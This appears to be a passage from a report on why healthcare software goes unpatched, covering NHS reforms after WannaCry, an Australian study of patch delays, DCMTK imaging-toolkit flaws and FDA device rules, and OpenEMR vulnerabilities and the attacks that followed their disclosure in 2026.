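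The government moved £21 million to major trauma centres and ambulance trusts, and found another £25 million for organisations that admitted they had not complied with serious alerts. It set aside an initial £150 million for the following years. The share of NHS systems running Windows XP fell from 4.7% at the time of the attack to 1.8% by early 2018.

NHS Digital had assessed 88 trusts before the WannaCry attack, and none had passed. By February 2018 it had assessed 200, and all had failed, some of them only because of patching. Rob Shaw, NHS Digital's deputy chief executive, told MPs that the standard was high and that many trusts had made progress towards it, though the results could not show how much because every trust had failed.

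In April 2018 Hillier called it "alarming" that the health service had not yet agreed its plans for acting on the lessons of the attack. The committee also asked the department to advise local organisations on how to patch with minimal disruption, as Shepherd reported in *One year after WannaCry, zero NHS trusts pass cyber security assessment*. In a 2025 report on the whole of government, the committee thought others could learn from the health department's progress, according to Digital Health's *‘Lessons can be learned’ from DHSC cyber progress, says PAC*. But it found that private companies were still hiring away the public sector's best security staff, and that old systems remained in use.

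### Four years of late patches in Australia

The WannaCry investigations explain in general terms why trusts were slow to install patches, but they do not track individual patches. The best record of individual patches comes from Australia. In *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022) studied a state government's health agency and the American company it paid to install security patches on its 1,500 servers. These servers supported the state's entire public health sector.

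The agency's teams and the contractor met every two weeks and kept spreadsheets of patching tasks, with dated notes on each one. The researchers analysed entries from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 meetings to understand them. They counted a task as delayed if it overran the agency's timetable. Staff had two days from a patch's release to collect it, until the end of the first week to decide which servers needed it, until the end of the second to test it, and until the end of the fourth to install it.

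Of 232 completed tasks, 132 were delayed and 57 were on time. The researchers excluded the rest, for example because they were duplicates or lacked an end date. These figures don't show that most patches were late. Each task was a row in the spreadsheet, such as a request to change a server's maintenance window or an error to investigate, and a patch that went in without trouble may not have had its own row.

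The researchers sorted the causes into nine types, in three groups. Most delayed tasks had several causes, and the 132 tasks produced 417 mentions of causes. The last column of the table is an inference from the researchers' descriptions, not one of their findings.

| Cause | Group | Share of mentions | Would an earlier or better patch have removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination between teams, hospitals and vendors | People | 24.9% | Mostly no, except time spent getting a vendor's help with errors |
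| Late information or materials | People | 16.8% | Partly, where a vendor released a patch late |
| Complicated or faulty patches | Technology | 13.7% | Partly: faults, but not conflicts with old software |
| Work that needed human expertise | Technology | 13.4% | Partly: tracing faults, but not rescheduling |
| Too little staff, equipment or time | Organisation | 9.6% | No |
| Internal approvals, change freezes and holidays | Organisation | 7.4% | No |
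| Services that could not stop | Organisation | 6.0% | Only if the patch needed fewer restarts |
| Limits of patching tools | Technology | 4.6% | Mostly no |
| Poor planning or execution | People | about 3.6% | Mostly no |

In total, people account for about 45% of mentions, technology for 32% and organisation for 23%. These shares measure how often each type of cause was mentioned, not how many days of delay it caused.

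Installation accounted for 54% of the delayed tasks, and testing and post-installation checks for 15% each. But the longest delays came before installation, in testing and in deciding which servers needed a patch, where tasks overran by 3.6 months on average.

### How one month's patches slipped

The November 2019 spreadsheet entries for the servers that held electronic medical records show how a delay could arise before the patches existed.

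Microsoft publishes patches on the second Tuesday of each month, which in November that year was the 12th. Under the agency's timetable, testing should have finished by 26 November. During testing, the contractor's engineers checked for conflicts with other software and for anything that had to be done on a server before the patches could be installed, such as changing a setting. The teams had planned to install the patches at one hospital on 27 November.

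But a change freeze, when nobody may alter the systems, ran from 15 November to 3 December. The teams noted the clash on 18 October and moved the November patches to a special session starting on 4 December, which replaced the usual December round. On 31 October the medical records team confirmed both changes, saying that it would install the November patches then "to keep compliance up".

The contractor's staff spent 15 to 20 hours a month redoing schedules when installations moved from the standard times. Hospitals normally had to approve the new dates because the servers would restart. One participant said staff always phoned the ambulance service before patching, even though it had already agreed, in case it was in the middle of an operation.

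The installation was only a week late, but the patches Microsoft published on 10 December were probably not installed until January. The teams had agreed to the delay 25 days before the November patches came out, so better patches could not have prevented it.

Other tasks took far longer. On 29 June 2018 the contractor asked to replace old versions of the Internet Explorer browser on a group of servers, a task planned to take one week. By 7 September the medical records team had yet to approve a price quotation. On 19 October the team's approval was still unconfirmed, and the contractor had not yet supplied a list of the servers. The task closed on 23 May 2019, almost 11 months after it began, although the new version had been available throughout.

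Sometimes the teams were waiting for managers to approve a change. In May 2019 they found that a server's nightly backup overlapped with its patching and slowed it down, so they proposed moving the patching from midnight to six in the morning. Five weeks later, the managers had not responded.

### What a better patch would have changed

Vendors sometimes released patches late. In June 2020 the teams were waiting for Microsoft to fix a critical flaw that they expected attackers to exploit soon, and six weeks later they noted there was still no update. But internal teams caused most of the delays in the "late information or materials" category, which makes up 16.8% of all mentions. Vendors therefore account for under 8.4% of all mentions, and that includes late support and information as well as late patches.

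The study probably understates how much an earlier patch would help, because the agency's deadlines ran from the day the vendor released the patch. If Microsoft took three months to write a fix, those months would not normally count as a delay. The figures therefore mostly cover what happened after a release, when a shortage of patches was seldom the main cause of delay.

Patches that were easier to install would have helped more. When a patch was faulty, engineers spent a long time tracing errors before they realised the patch was the cause, and then had to wait for the vendor's support. Some patches needed several restarts and would not fit into the usual four-hour maintenance window, so the teams had to arrange a longer one, which hospitals were reluctant to approve.

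AI-written patches that stop an attack but change what the program does, like those described in the previous section, would add to this work. More patches could also add to it. Dissanayake and colleagues list the rising rate of releases as a cause of delay, because each new patch brings more dependencies on other software for staff to manage.

Missed patches also slow down later ones. By late morning on 31 May 2017, the contractor had completed only 72.9% of a round of installations, because the servers turned out to need updates from 2016 as well. The teams had to book two more maintenance windows to finish.

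### How far two organisations can stand for hospitals

Dissanayake and colleagues studied two organisations, but these were the two sides of a single contract, so the study describes only one way of organising the work. Splitting the work between an agency and a contractor creates handovers and approvals that a hospital patching its own servers would avoid. A small hospital might have fewer people to consult, but it might also have fewer staff to apply the patches. The researchers expect delays from management approval and staff shortages to vary from place to place. They think complicated patches, the need for skilled staff and the difficulty of interrupting a service are likely to cause delays elsewhere too.

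The study may also exaggerate the role of coordination, because it relies on spreadsheets that the teams used to run their joint meetings. The notes in them focus on who was waiting for whom, and might leave out a week that an engineer spent solving a technical problem alone.

In both England and Australia, IT staff had a patch and needed the people running a clinical service to let them interrupt it. More than half of the organisations in Smart's English review blamed fear of downtime. In Australia, services that could not stop made up only 6% of mentions, but the researchers counted much of the wait for hospitals to approve a date as a coordination delay. That wait was a leading cause of the coordination delays, and the hospitals hesitated because the servers would have to restart.

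The more recent figures from Cobalt (2025) and Check Point (2026) measure only how long fixes took, so they cannot be used to check the Australian breakdown of causes. That breakdown covers only servers, not desktop computers or medical devices. For medical devices, the manufacturer usually has to approve a patch before the hospital can schedule it.

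## Medical devices: a flaw in the DCMTK imaging toolkit

Usually only the manufacturer can supply a fix for a medical device, even when anyone can download the corrected code. Hospitals faced this problem in 2026 with DCMTK, an open-source toolkit that manufacturers build into medical imaging systems. Its maintainers began publishing fixes for five vulnerabilities the day after they received the report. When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned hospitals about the flaws seven weeks later, no numbered release of the toolkit included the fixes yet.

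### Five flaws in a shared toolkit

Scanners, image archives and viewing stations exchange images through a standard called DICOM. DCMTK, a toolkit from the German research institute OFFIS, implements large parts of that standard, according to OFFIS's *What is the DICOM standard?*. A manufacturer that uses the toolkit doesn't have to write that code itself.

The software engineer Abhinav Agarwal found the flaws in unfamiliar code within a week. HIPAA Journal (2026) reports that Agarwal used ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT, then confirmed the findings by hand. The table follows the descriptions in *OFFIS DCMTK* (Agarwal, 2026), with severity scores out of ten.

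| Flaw | Severity | Software at risk | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-50003 | 9.8 | Programs that fetch images in a "bit-preserving" mode | Write files outside the intended folder, from a malicious image server |
| CVE-2026-52868 | 8.2 | DCMTK's worklist server | Read patients' scheduling records from another folder |
| CVE-2026-44628 | 7.5 | DCMTK's worklist server | Crash the process |
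| CVE-2026-50254 | 7.5 | Programs that accept DICOM connections | Use up the memory until the service stops |
| CVE-2026-35505 | 7.5 | The same programs, and some that make connections | Use up the memory until the service stops |

A worklist is the list of booked examinations that a scanner fetches so that staff need not type in each patient's details. DCMTK's worklist server keeps separate lists in separate folders. A scanner requests a list by sending a name of up to 16 characters, and the server used that name, unchecked, to find the folder. An attacker could send a name containing the symbols for "go up one folder" to make the server look outside the area it was supposed to use. If the server found a valid worklist there, an ordinary query returned the patients' records. The attacker could not read just any file, because the name had to be short and the other folder had to contain the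 right kinds of files.

Agarwal reported the flaws on 11 May 2026. The maintainers published the first fix on 12 May and the last on 29 May, and CISA issued its advisory, ICSMA-26-181-01, on 30 June. In *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, Agarwal attributes the quick response to the quality of the report, which gave the cause of each flaw, the exact lines of code and a way to reproduce it. AI models had also tried to refute the findings before Agarwal reviewed them. By contrast, the curl project stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026, after a flood of poor AI-generated reports cut the share it could confirm from above 15% to below 5%.

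From 12 May, attackers could study the fixes in DCMTK's public code, while hospitals had no advisory explaining why the changes mattered. Agarwal compares this with a 2025 release from Ivanti, a maker of network equipment. The security firm Mandiant thought attackers linked to China had probably found the flaw by studying that release, and they were exploiting the flaw weeks before Ivanti's advisory. The DCMTK advisory reports no attacks. Agarwal suggests that when a fix has to be made public before a release is ready, the people coordinating the disclosure should publish an interim warning instead of waiting for the planned date.

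### Why hospitals had nothing to install

MITRE's *CVE-2026-50003* (2026), the public record of the most serious flaw, links to a snapshot of the corrected source code and recommends downloading the latest release "once it becomes available". A programmer can compile the snapshot into a working program, but a hospital has no way to install that program in a scanner it has bought. The scanner contains its own copy of DCMTK, which the manufacturer compiled with the rest of the scanner's software, perhaps years earlier and perhaps with alterations.

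Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, had the source code and the authority to publish its own builds. Debian (2026) had a proposed update ready on 7 July, a week after the advisory. Its volunteers copied the fixes into version 3.6.9, the older version that Debian distributes, rather than waiting for a new DCMTK release. A hospital laboratory that runs Debian's copy of DCMTK on its own server could use such an update, but the update would not change the copy inside a scanner.

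A device maker could have done the same work as Debian, then tested the result on its own products. A numbered release would have made this easier by giving the maker a fixed version to test and record. DCMTK's roadmap page, *Next Minor Release 3.7.1*, lists 20 of the 22 tasks for that version as complete. About half of the 22 concern memory errors or other flaws of the kind attackers use. But Agarwal reports, in an article written after 23 July, that the project never produced a numbered release with the five fixes.

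It is also unclear whether the fixes have reached any scanner. Agarwal names no manufacturer that has shipped them, and CISA's advisory does not name the products that contain DCMTK. Blue Goat Cyber's *OFFIS DCMTK Toolkit*, a consultancy's note for manufacturers, advises them to treat the advisory as applying to them if their product contains the toolkit. Manufacturers now have more advisories to check. Japan's vulnerability database, JVN (2026), lists an October advisory from CISA on dcm4che, another DICOM toolkit, and a new advisory on DCMTK itself from 1 December.

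Even with the corrected code, a device maker must work out which flaws affect each product. OFFIS describes its worklist server as "demonstrative", and a scanner that only sends images may not include it. If so, the two worklist flaws would not affect the scanner, but the memory flaws might. Meanwhile, hospitals can keep imaging equipment on a trusted network, as Agarwal recommends. Agarwal's other advice, such as avoiding the bit-preserving mode, helps only if the maker discloses whether the device uses that mode and lets the hospital change the setting.

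### What US law requires of manufacturers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before their makers may sell them in the United States. In the common 510(k) procedure, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Congress added security requirements in December 2022 through section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and these requirements took effect on 29 March 2023.

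The section covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's guidance on applying the section, broadly interprets the ability to connect. A device with only a USB port counts, even if its maker never meant it to go online.

A maker applying to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the sale, including a procedure for handling reports from outsiders. It must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device. The maker must make patches available for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. Failing to meet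 the patching requirements is a prohibited act under the law.

Section 524B doesn't set a number of days for either kind of patch. The FDA expects each manufacturer to justify its own patch cycle based on risk, so a surgical robot would probably need a shorter cycle than a thermometer. The manufacturer also has to make the patch available, which is different from installing it on every device.

These requirements don't cover many older devices, because a maker has to meet them only when it submits an application. If a maker started selling a scanner in 2018 and has since made no changes that need a new application, section 524B does not require it to produce a component list or a patching plan for that scanner. Other FDA rules on quality and safety still apply.

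### Does the FDA forbid patching?

The FDA states in a fact sheet that makers "can always update a medical device for cybersecurity" and that it does not typically need to review changes made solely for that purpose. Suzanne Schwartz, an FDA official, told MedTech Intelligence that the agency regards such changes as "akin to device enhancements". Yet people in hospitals and device companies have long believed that a security patch needs the FDA's approval. The agency has contradicted this belief repeatedly, and Indiana University's *FDA guidelines* lists it as a myth.

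The exact rule depends partly on the danger to patients. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) distinguishes controlled risk, where the remaining chance of patient harm is acceptably low, from uncontrolled risk, where it is not. Makers judge the risk by how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt. The FDA calls patches for controlled risks "routine" and typically does not review them in advance. Makers generally don't have to report them as corrections either, though makers of the highest-risk devices list them in a periodic report.

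Patient harm here means physical injury, not a leak of medical records, so a patch for the DCMTK flaw that exposed scheduling records would normally be routine. Flaws that stop a service are harder to classify. If the worklist fails, staff might only have to type in names by hand, but losing images during emergency treatment could injure someone. The same library flaw could therefore be a controlled risk in one product and an uncontrolled risk in another.

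When the risk is uncontrolled, the maker must report it to the FDA. The agency does not intend to enforce this rule if nobody has died or suffered serious harm, the maker belongs to a group that shares information about threats, and it meets two time limits. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it must warn customers, identify interim protections and have a plan. Within 60 days, it must fix the flaw, test the change and distribute the patch. A maker that first learned of an uncontrolled DCMTK risk from the advisory of 30 June would have had until 29 August to distribute the patch. These conditions apply only to avoiding a report and do not set a general 60-day deadline for medical patches.

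Device makers sometimes correct a security flaw through a recall, which for software can mean updating it where it is installed. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a November recall of widely used imaging software.

Some changes do need a new review. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, the device maker first asks whether a change is made only to strengthen security and has no other effect on the device. If so, the maker often won't need a new 510(k). If the change has other effects, the maker must work through further questions about safety and performance.

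| Change | New FDA review before release? |
|---|---|
| A security patch with no other effect on the device | Usually not |
| A patch that only prevents a leak of patient records | Usually not |
| A patch for an uncontrolled risk of patient harm | Sometimes; the maker must assess the change |
| New encryption or login methods, new connections or a new way of delivering updates | Possibly |
| A different operating system | Possibly, if it significantly affects how the device works |
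| A security patch combined with a new feature that needs review | Not for the patch, if the maker can release it separately |

The most urgent patches are less clearly exempt from a new FDA submission than routine ones. Under the 2017 guidance, a change intended to significantly affect a device's safety, for example by reducing a known risk, likely needs a new submission. Small changes also add up, because the maker has to compare the device with the version the FDA last cleared rather than with its most recent version.

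### What the manufacturer must test

Makers must test every patch, whether or not the FDA reviews it. The agency's rules treat a patch, a hot fix and a "tweak" as design changes, so the maker must verify that the new software meets its specification and validate that the device still works as intended. It must also confirm that the patch stops the attack without exposing the device to other risks, and document the work. If a test gives an unexpected result, the maker must reconsider whether the change needs a new submission.

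After installing a corrected copy of DCMTK on a scanner, the maker might confirm that the scanner rejects the malicious requests and still exchanges images with other companies' archives. It might also check that each image still goes into the right patient's record and that the scanner can handle a full day's work without running out of memory. Some of these tests need the actual scanner rather than a simulation. AI could write test programs and shorten the analysis, but the maker would still have to run the tests and accept the results.

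Neither the FDA nor OFFIS does this testing. According to the FDA's fact sheet, a company that puts off-the-shelf software in a device is responsible for how the software performs there. DCMTK's licence, reproduced in Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*, encourages commercial use as long as the product's vendor takes on all warranty and liability claims.

So FDA approval is usually a poor explanation for an unpatched device. It can delay a large redesign, but the agency lets makers release most ordinary security patches once they have tested them. A hospital that hears "the FDA won't allow it" can reasonably ask the maker which part of the change needs an FDA submission and whether it has sent one.

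### How a scanner ties a hospital to its maker

Suppose a hospital bought a CT scanner in 2015 whose control computer ran Windows 7. The X-ray equipment might last well over ten years, but Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 7 in January 2020. After that, the hospital depended on the scanner's maker to obtain extended support or move the software to a newer version of Windows.

Moving it to the new version could be a big job, because the programs that control the scanner's moving parts may not work with that version and the computer may be too old. The maker would have to adapt the software, test the whole scanner again and perhaps submit the change to the FDA. Unless it charged for the upgrade, the maker would earn little from this work, and it might prefer to sell the hospital a new scanner.

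The hospital's engineers could try to install a fix themselves, but many devices run only software that carries the maker's digital signature. The device checks the signature with a key stored inside it and rejects any program that someone has altered. The FDA recommends that devices check whether their software is authentic, since an attacker could otherwise install a harmful version. But the check also blocks a good patch from a hospital engineer, because only the maker can sign software for the device.

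Even if the device accepts unsigned software, the service contract may be an obstacle. It might allow only the maker's technicians to change the scanner, or release the maker from promised repair times if anyone else changes it. An unapproved change can also give the maker grounds to refuse a warranty claim. If the scanner later gave a patient the wrong dose, the hospital would have to show that its patch had not caused the error, without access to the maker's test records.

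DiMe, a digital medicine society, notes in its summary of FDA advice on off-the-shelf software that hospitals rarely have the technical resources to maintain device software on their own. The FDA does accept that hospitals may need to patch devices, and recommends that they work closely with the manufacturer when they do.

Once the maker stops supporting the scanner, the hospital may be left with a legacy system it cannot change. The FDA advises makers to plan how they will transfer the security risk to the customer, and to explain that the risk will probably grow. The hospital may take on that risk without receiving the source code, the signing key or the right to use them.

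### What a purchase contract can require

A hospital has the most influence over a device maker before it signs the purchase contract, while the maker still has competitors. Agarwal recommends requiring suppliers to disclose the components in their products, monitor those components for fixes, and state whether each advisory applies to each product. With those requirements in its contract, the hospital could have asked on 30 June whether its scanner contained DCMTK and was affected by the five flaws, and received an answer without having to investigate the software on its own.

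The component list has to be up to date and machine-readable, as the FDA recommends, so that staff can search hundreds of devices at once. It should also record how the maker has changed each component, because a version number alone can mislead. Agarwal lists DCMTK 3.7.0 as vulnerable, which must be right because it was the latest release and no release yet had the fixes. HIPAA Journal and Blue Goat Cyber both describe the flaws as affecting versions before 3.7.0, so a search based on their description would miss 3.7.0. Debian's corrected copy still has the number 3.6.9, so a search for old version numbers would flag it even though it has been fixed.

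A contract that sets a deadline for fixes needs to say when the clock starts. If the maker has 60 days from a component's next numbered release, the clock would not have started when the DCMTK fixes appeared, because there was no release. The hospital would do better to count from the public fix or advisory, whichever comes first, and to set a separate, shorter deadline for the maker to state whether the product is affected. The contract should also define delivery as a tested update that the hospital can install, or that the maker will install if only the maker is allowed to.

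Makers of newer devices already have much of this information. The FDA recommends that the security plan they submit include a timeline for producing patches and how quickly the maker can deliver patches to devices. A hospital can ask for the same figures in the contract, with a price reduction or a right to cancel if the maker misses them. It can also ask how long the maker will support the device, including its operating system, and compare that with how long it expects to use the device.

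A large hospital group can refuse to buy without these terms, but a small rural hospital may have only one realistic supplier and no lawyer who specialises in software. The terms also do little for scanners that hospitals already own, except when a service contract comes up for renewal. For those scanners, Agarwal recommends that someone own each decision and set a date for it, because "Waiting on vendor" does not count as a decision.

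### Making a fix without the manufacturer

Hospitals depend on manufacturers partly because they lack the source code, and AI may remove that obstacle. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that used to take volunteer teams years. A repair company serving many hospitals might do the same for a scanner's software, correct the flaw and build a new version.

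Games suit this method because AI agents can automatically check their work against the original, as TechSpot explained in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). The same check could help the repair company reconstruct a scanner's existing software. It would be much less useful for the patch, because the patched program should behave differently from the original during an attack and identically otherwise. The company would need its own thorough tests to confirm this. AI agents still make mistakes at this step even with the real source code, as the PatchBench results showed.

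The company could skip much of the reconstruction for DCMTK because the library's source code and fixes are public. If the scanner stores DCMTK as a separate file, an engineer might replace that file with a corrected version. If the maker compiled it into a larger program, AI could help find the vulnerable instructions and change only those. Either way, the engineer would have to account for any changes the maker had made to the library.

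The remaining technical obstacles have more to do with the scanner than with the code. An engineer has to copy the software, which may be encrypted, off the scanner and then make the scanner run the changed version without the maker's signature. Bypassing the signature check could make the scanner less secure. The engineer also needs a scanner to test on, and few hospitals have one to spare. The maker's next update might then fail to install, or might overwrite the repair and bring the flaw back.

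Better AI would not settle the legal questions. Software licences often forbid reverse engineering, and US copyright law restricts breaking digital locks. An exemption since 2021 allows this when necessary to maintain or repair medical devices, but it's less clear that it covers a rewritten program. Under FDA rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use becomes a remanufacturer, with many of a manufacturer's duties. A narrow security patch might not count as a significant change, but the hospital or repair company would have to be able to defend that judgement.

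After a patch, someone qualified also has to confirm that the scanner is still safe to use. A bad patch could make the scanner produce a normal-looking image with slightly wrong measurements, and a doctor might plan treatment from it. Checking for this takes physicists, test objects of known size and density, and knowledge of how the scanner should behave. A hospital's physicists already do some of these checks after repairs, but they may not know which parts of the software a patch could affect.

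When a scanner's maker still supports it, pressing the maker for an update would generally make more sense than unofficial repair. The maker has the source code, the signing key and the test equipment, and AI can speed up its programming too. The case for unofficial repair is stronger when the maker has gone out of business or refuses to patch a device that a hospital cannot afford to replace. Hospitals could share the cost of one well-tested repair, but somebody would still have to accept liability for it.

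AI could be useful sooner for inspecting devices than for changing them. An engineer with a copy of the scanner's software could use AI to check whether it contains DCMTK's vulnerable functions, which would give the hospital a specific finding to raise with the maker. Inspecting the software leaves the scanner as the maker tested it, although the licence may restrict even inspection.

When a hospital buys a new device, it can ask for source code escrow, in which the maker deposits its code with a third party that releases it if the maker closes or ends support. The deposit would also have to include the build tools, the test procedures and some way to sign new versions, because someone repairing the device later with only the source code would still face most of the same problems.

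## Clinics that run their own records software: OpenEMR in 2026

OpenEMR is a free, open-source system for patients' records, appointments, prescriptions and bills. Providers that are short of money often choose it because it has no licence fees. More than 100,000 health care providers with over 200 million patients use it, according to project figures cited in the HIPAA Journal's *AI Analysis Identifies 38 Flaws in OpenEMR Platform*. A clinic that runs OpenEMR on its own server doesn't have to wait for a manufacturer and can install a new release the day the project publishes it.

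### AISLE's fixes

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing security flaws, started running its analyser on OpenEMR's code in mid-December 2025 and reported the first flaws in mid-January 2026. By the end of March it had found 38 flaws that received CVE numbers. According to AISLE, these accounted for more than half of the security advisories OpenEMR published that quarter. The best-known earlier audit, by a human team in 2018, found 23.

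Some of these flaws were simple omissions. For example, a program with permission to see one patient's care team received the care teams of every patient in the system. OpenEMR already had code to limit the results to one patient but never ran it.

AISLE proposed a fix for each of the 38 flaws, using functions already in OpenEMR. It wrote the patch for one critical flaw, and in other cases the maintainers adapted its proposals. Most of the fixes came out in version 8.0.0 on 11 February, about four weeks after the first reports, and the rest came out in three smaller releases in March. AISLE says its proposals significantly shortened the work, which is plausible, but nobody knows how long the maintainers would have taken without them.

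At least one flaw became public before clinics could install a fix. It let any logged-in user fax any file on the server, including patients' documents, to an outside number. AISLE's *CVE-2026-24488* lists versions through 8.0.0 as vulnerable, with no known patched version at the time of publication.

Certification gave some clinics a reason to upgrade. Version 8 had US government certification. OpenEMR Foundation's *OpenEMR Version 8 Released* (13 February 2026) told users to upgrade by 1 March to keep their systems certified. A clinic that met this deadline got most of AISLE's fixes within three weeks of their release, but it had to upgrade again to get the March fixes.

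### A hundred reports in the queue

AISLE had not found all of OpenEMR's vulnerabilities. By 21 July, the maintainers had about 100 vulnerability reports waiting, some potentially critical, according to OpenEMR's weekly meeting notes (2026). The reports came from research firms, students and security professionals. The project does not pay the people who report vulnerabilities, but it credits them publicly when it publishes an advisory. Several of them were becoming impatient.

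OpenEMR (2026) identified validation as the bottleneck in clearing the backlog at a meeting on 4 August. Producing a fix was quick, but checking it against the full set of tests added about an hour. A hundred fixes would need about 100 hours of checking, in a project that relies heavily on a few people. Brady Miller, the doctor who runs the OpenEMR Foundation, made 166 of the 276 changes recorded in the contributor list for version 8.3.0 (OpenEMR, 2026).

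The maintainers kept security fixes private until release so that attackers couldn't study them first, which made the fixes harder to test. GitHub, which hosts the code, runs automated tests free on public code but charges for private code. Private testing would have cost at least $3,600 a year, and in July the project was still looking for a sponsor. Until then, the maintainers had reviewed security fixes by hand, merged them and "hoped for the best".

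To test the module that sends faxes and text messages, they also needed test accounts from the companies that carry the messages. Without these accounts, they could fix the vulnerability but could not confirm that a clinic's faxes would still go through. AI could write the fix, but they would still have to get the accounts from those companies.

One researcher got tired of waiting and published a set of flaws before the 4 August meeting. The maintainers thought the outside body that issued the CVE numbers had rated some of them too severely, because those flaws depended on settings an administrator had to turn on. But users' contracts can require them to patch flaws with high severity ratings, so the maintainers had to produce fixes anyway. On 3 August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-39932* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, listed a critical flaw in versions up to 8.2.0. Version 8.3.0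 came out 15 days later.

Many of the more than 100 OpenEMR vulnerabilities whose CVE records appeared in November probably came from the July queue. VulnCheck, the security company that criticised Anthropic's Glasswing figures, can issue CVE numbers and published a large share of the November records. MITRE's *CVE-2026-40508* (2026), which VulnCheck issued in August, credits a researcher at Pellera Technologies with finding the flaw. The November flaws may likewise have come from many separate finders, unlike AISLE's 38. Some of these finders very likely used AI, since anyone can run a model on open-source code, but it's unclear how many of the flaws AI found.

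### From release to first attack

VulnCheck set up real but deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR as decoys in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the first attacks arrived on 9 November, a day after VulnCheck published its first batch of flaws.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the first recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | AISLE reports its first flaws | About 300 |
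| 11 February | Version 8.0.0, with most of AISLE's fixes | 271 |
| 25 February | A file-reading flaw in the fax module becomes public, already fixed in 7.0.4 | 257 |
| March | Three releases with AISLE's other fixes | 223 to 253 |
| 18 August | Version 8.3.0, with further fixes to the fax module | 83 |
| 13 September | The project publishes two flaws fixed in version 8.4.0 | 57 |
| 26 October | Version 8.5.0 | 14 |
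| 8 November | VulnCheck publishes its first batch | 1 |
| 9 November | First recorded attack | 0 |
| 13 November | VulnCheck publishes its second batch | |
| 27 November | End of the period in which VulnCheck counted attacks | |

A clinic therefore had 14 days to install version 8.5.0 before the first recorded attack, and for some flaws it had much longer. *OpenEMR advisories cover portal, fax and FHIR flaws* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw in the fax module, disclosed by the project on 18 August, that let any clinical or clerical account read and write files on the server. It has the same effects as one of the flaws that attackers used in November, so it is probably the same flaw. If so, clinics had 83 days to install the fix. But the flaw got its CVE number only in November, so a scanner that looks for CVE numbers would have missed it for the first 82 of those days.

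The fax module had needed a similar fix before. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24849* (2026) describes the flaw of 25 February, which was in the code for one fax service. The August advisory covered the code for two other services; according to the advisory, the maintainers had already strengthened a third. Ferris argues that a mistake tends to come back in the next advisory when a patch corrects only one instance of it. A clinic that had installed every fix available in February would still have been vulnerable through this module until August.

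Between 9 and 27 November, the decoys recorded 1,053 attacks on eight vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit 10 Veeam and OpenEMR Vulnerabilities in Active Cyberattacks* (2026) advises users to install version 8.5.0, which presumably fixes all eight, though some of the fixes came earlier.

| Vulnerability | What it exposed | CVE published | Fixed in | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-124469 | The database | November | 8.5.0 or earlier | 594 |
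| CVE-2026-124450 | Files on the server | November, though the project probably disclosed the flaw on 18 August | Probably 8.3.0 | 168 |
| CVE-2026-124490 | Files on the server | November | 8.5.0 or earlier | 105 |
| CVE-2026-124446 | Files on the server | November | 8.5.0 or earlier | 87 |
| CVE-2026-24849 | Files on the server | 25 February | 7.0.4 | 56 |
| CVE-2026-126443 | The patient search | November | 8.5.0 or earlier | 36 |
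| CVE-2026-32238 | Control of the server | Earlier in 2026 | 8.5.0 or earlier | 6 |
| CVE-2026-124488 | Forms that record patients' visits | November | 8.5.0 or earlier | 1 |

The attackers stole the passwords to the decoys' databases, took control of servers and left back doors so they could return. In a clinic, those databases would hold the patients' records. One attacker needed less than four minutes to steal a password and confirm that it was possible to plant a program on the server.

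Clinics had little warning. On 9 November, the day the attacks began, Ferris noted that none of the three advisories in the article mentioned exploitation. *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026) reported that CISA's KEV catalogue still listed no OpenEMR vulnerabilities as of 30 November, so a clinic that used the catalogue to decide what to patch first would have had no reason to hurry.

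### What the decoys cannot show

VulnCheck put its decoys online only after the flaws had become public, so they could not record earlier attacks. Someone who had studied the code of version 8.5.0 could have attacked a real clinic in October. Clinics therefore had at most fourteen days after that release before attacks began.

The number of attacks is also a poor guide to the number of attackers or victims. All 1,053 came from 12 internet addresses, and 637 of the attacks came in a burst on 17 November. A program that repeats the same request can produce hundreds of recorded attacks on one machine.

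The decoys also differed from typical clinics. In the campaign against the most-attacked flaw, the attackers logged in with OpenEMR's default password, according to ThreatRoundup's *OpenEMR Attacked a Day After Disclosure* (2026). A clinic that had changed the password would have blocked that attempt, though not an attacker with a stolen staff password. None of the decoys was in the United States, where many clinics use OpenEMR.

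The decoys cannot show how many real clinics were running outdated versions in November, or how many of those clinics attackers broke into. There seems to be no public count of internet-facing OpenEMR installations by version. The closest substitute is an estimate, in the notes of the July meeting, that about 90% of installations are not regularly updated. Almost no one except large organisations updates quickly. Stephen Waite, one of the maintainers, admitted to updating about once a year.

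This is a rough estimate by people who know the software well, not a survey result, and the project warns that its AI-assisted meeting summaries may contain mistakes. Even if the true share is much lower, many clinics would have missed the deadline. A clinic that updates once a year on an arbitrary date has about a 4% chance of updating in any given 14 days, and a 23% chance in 83 days. Most such clinics would still have had the August flaw in November, so releasing that fix a few weeks sooner would have protected few of them.

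### What an upgrade asks of a small clinic

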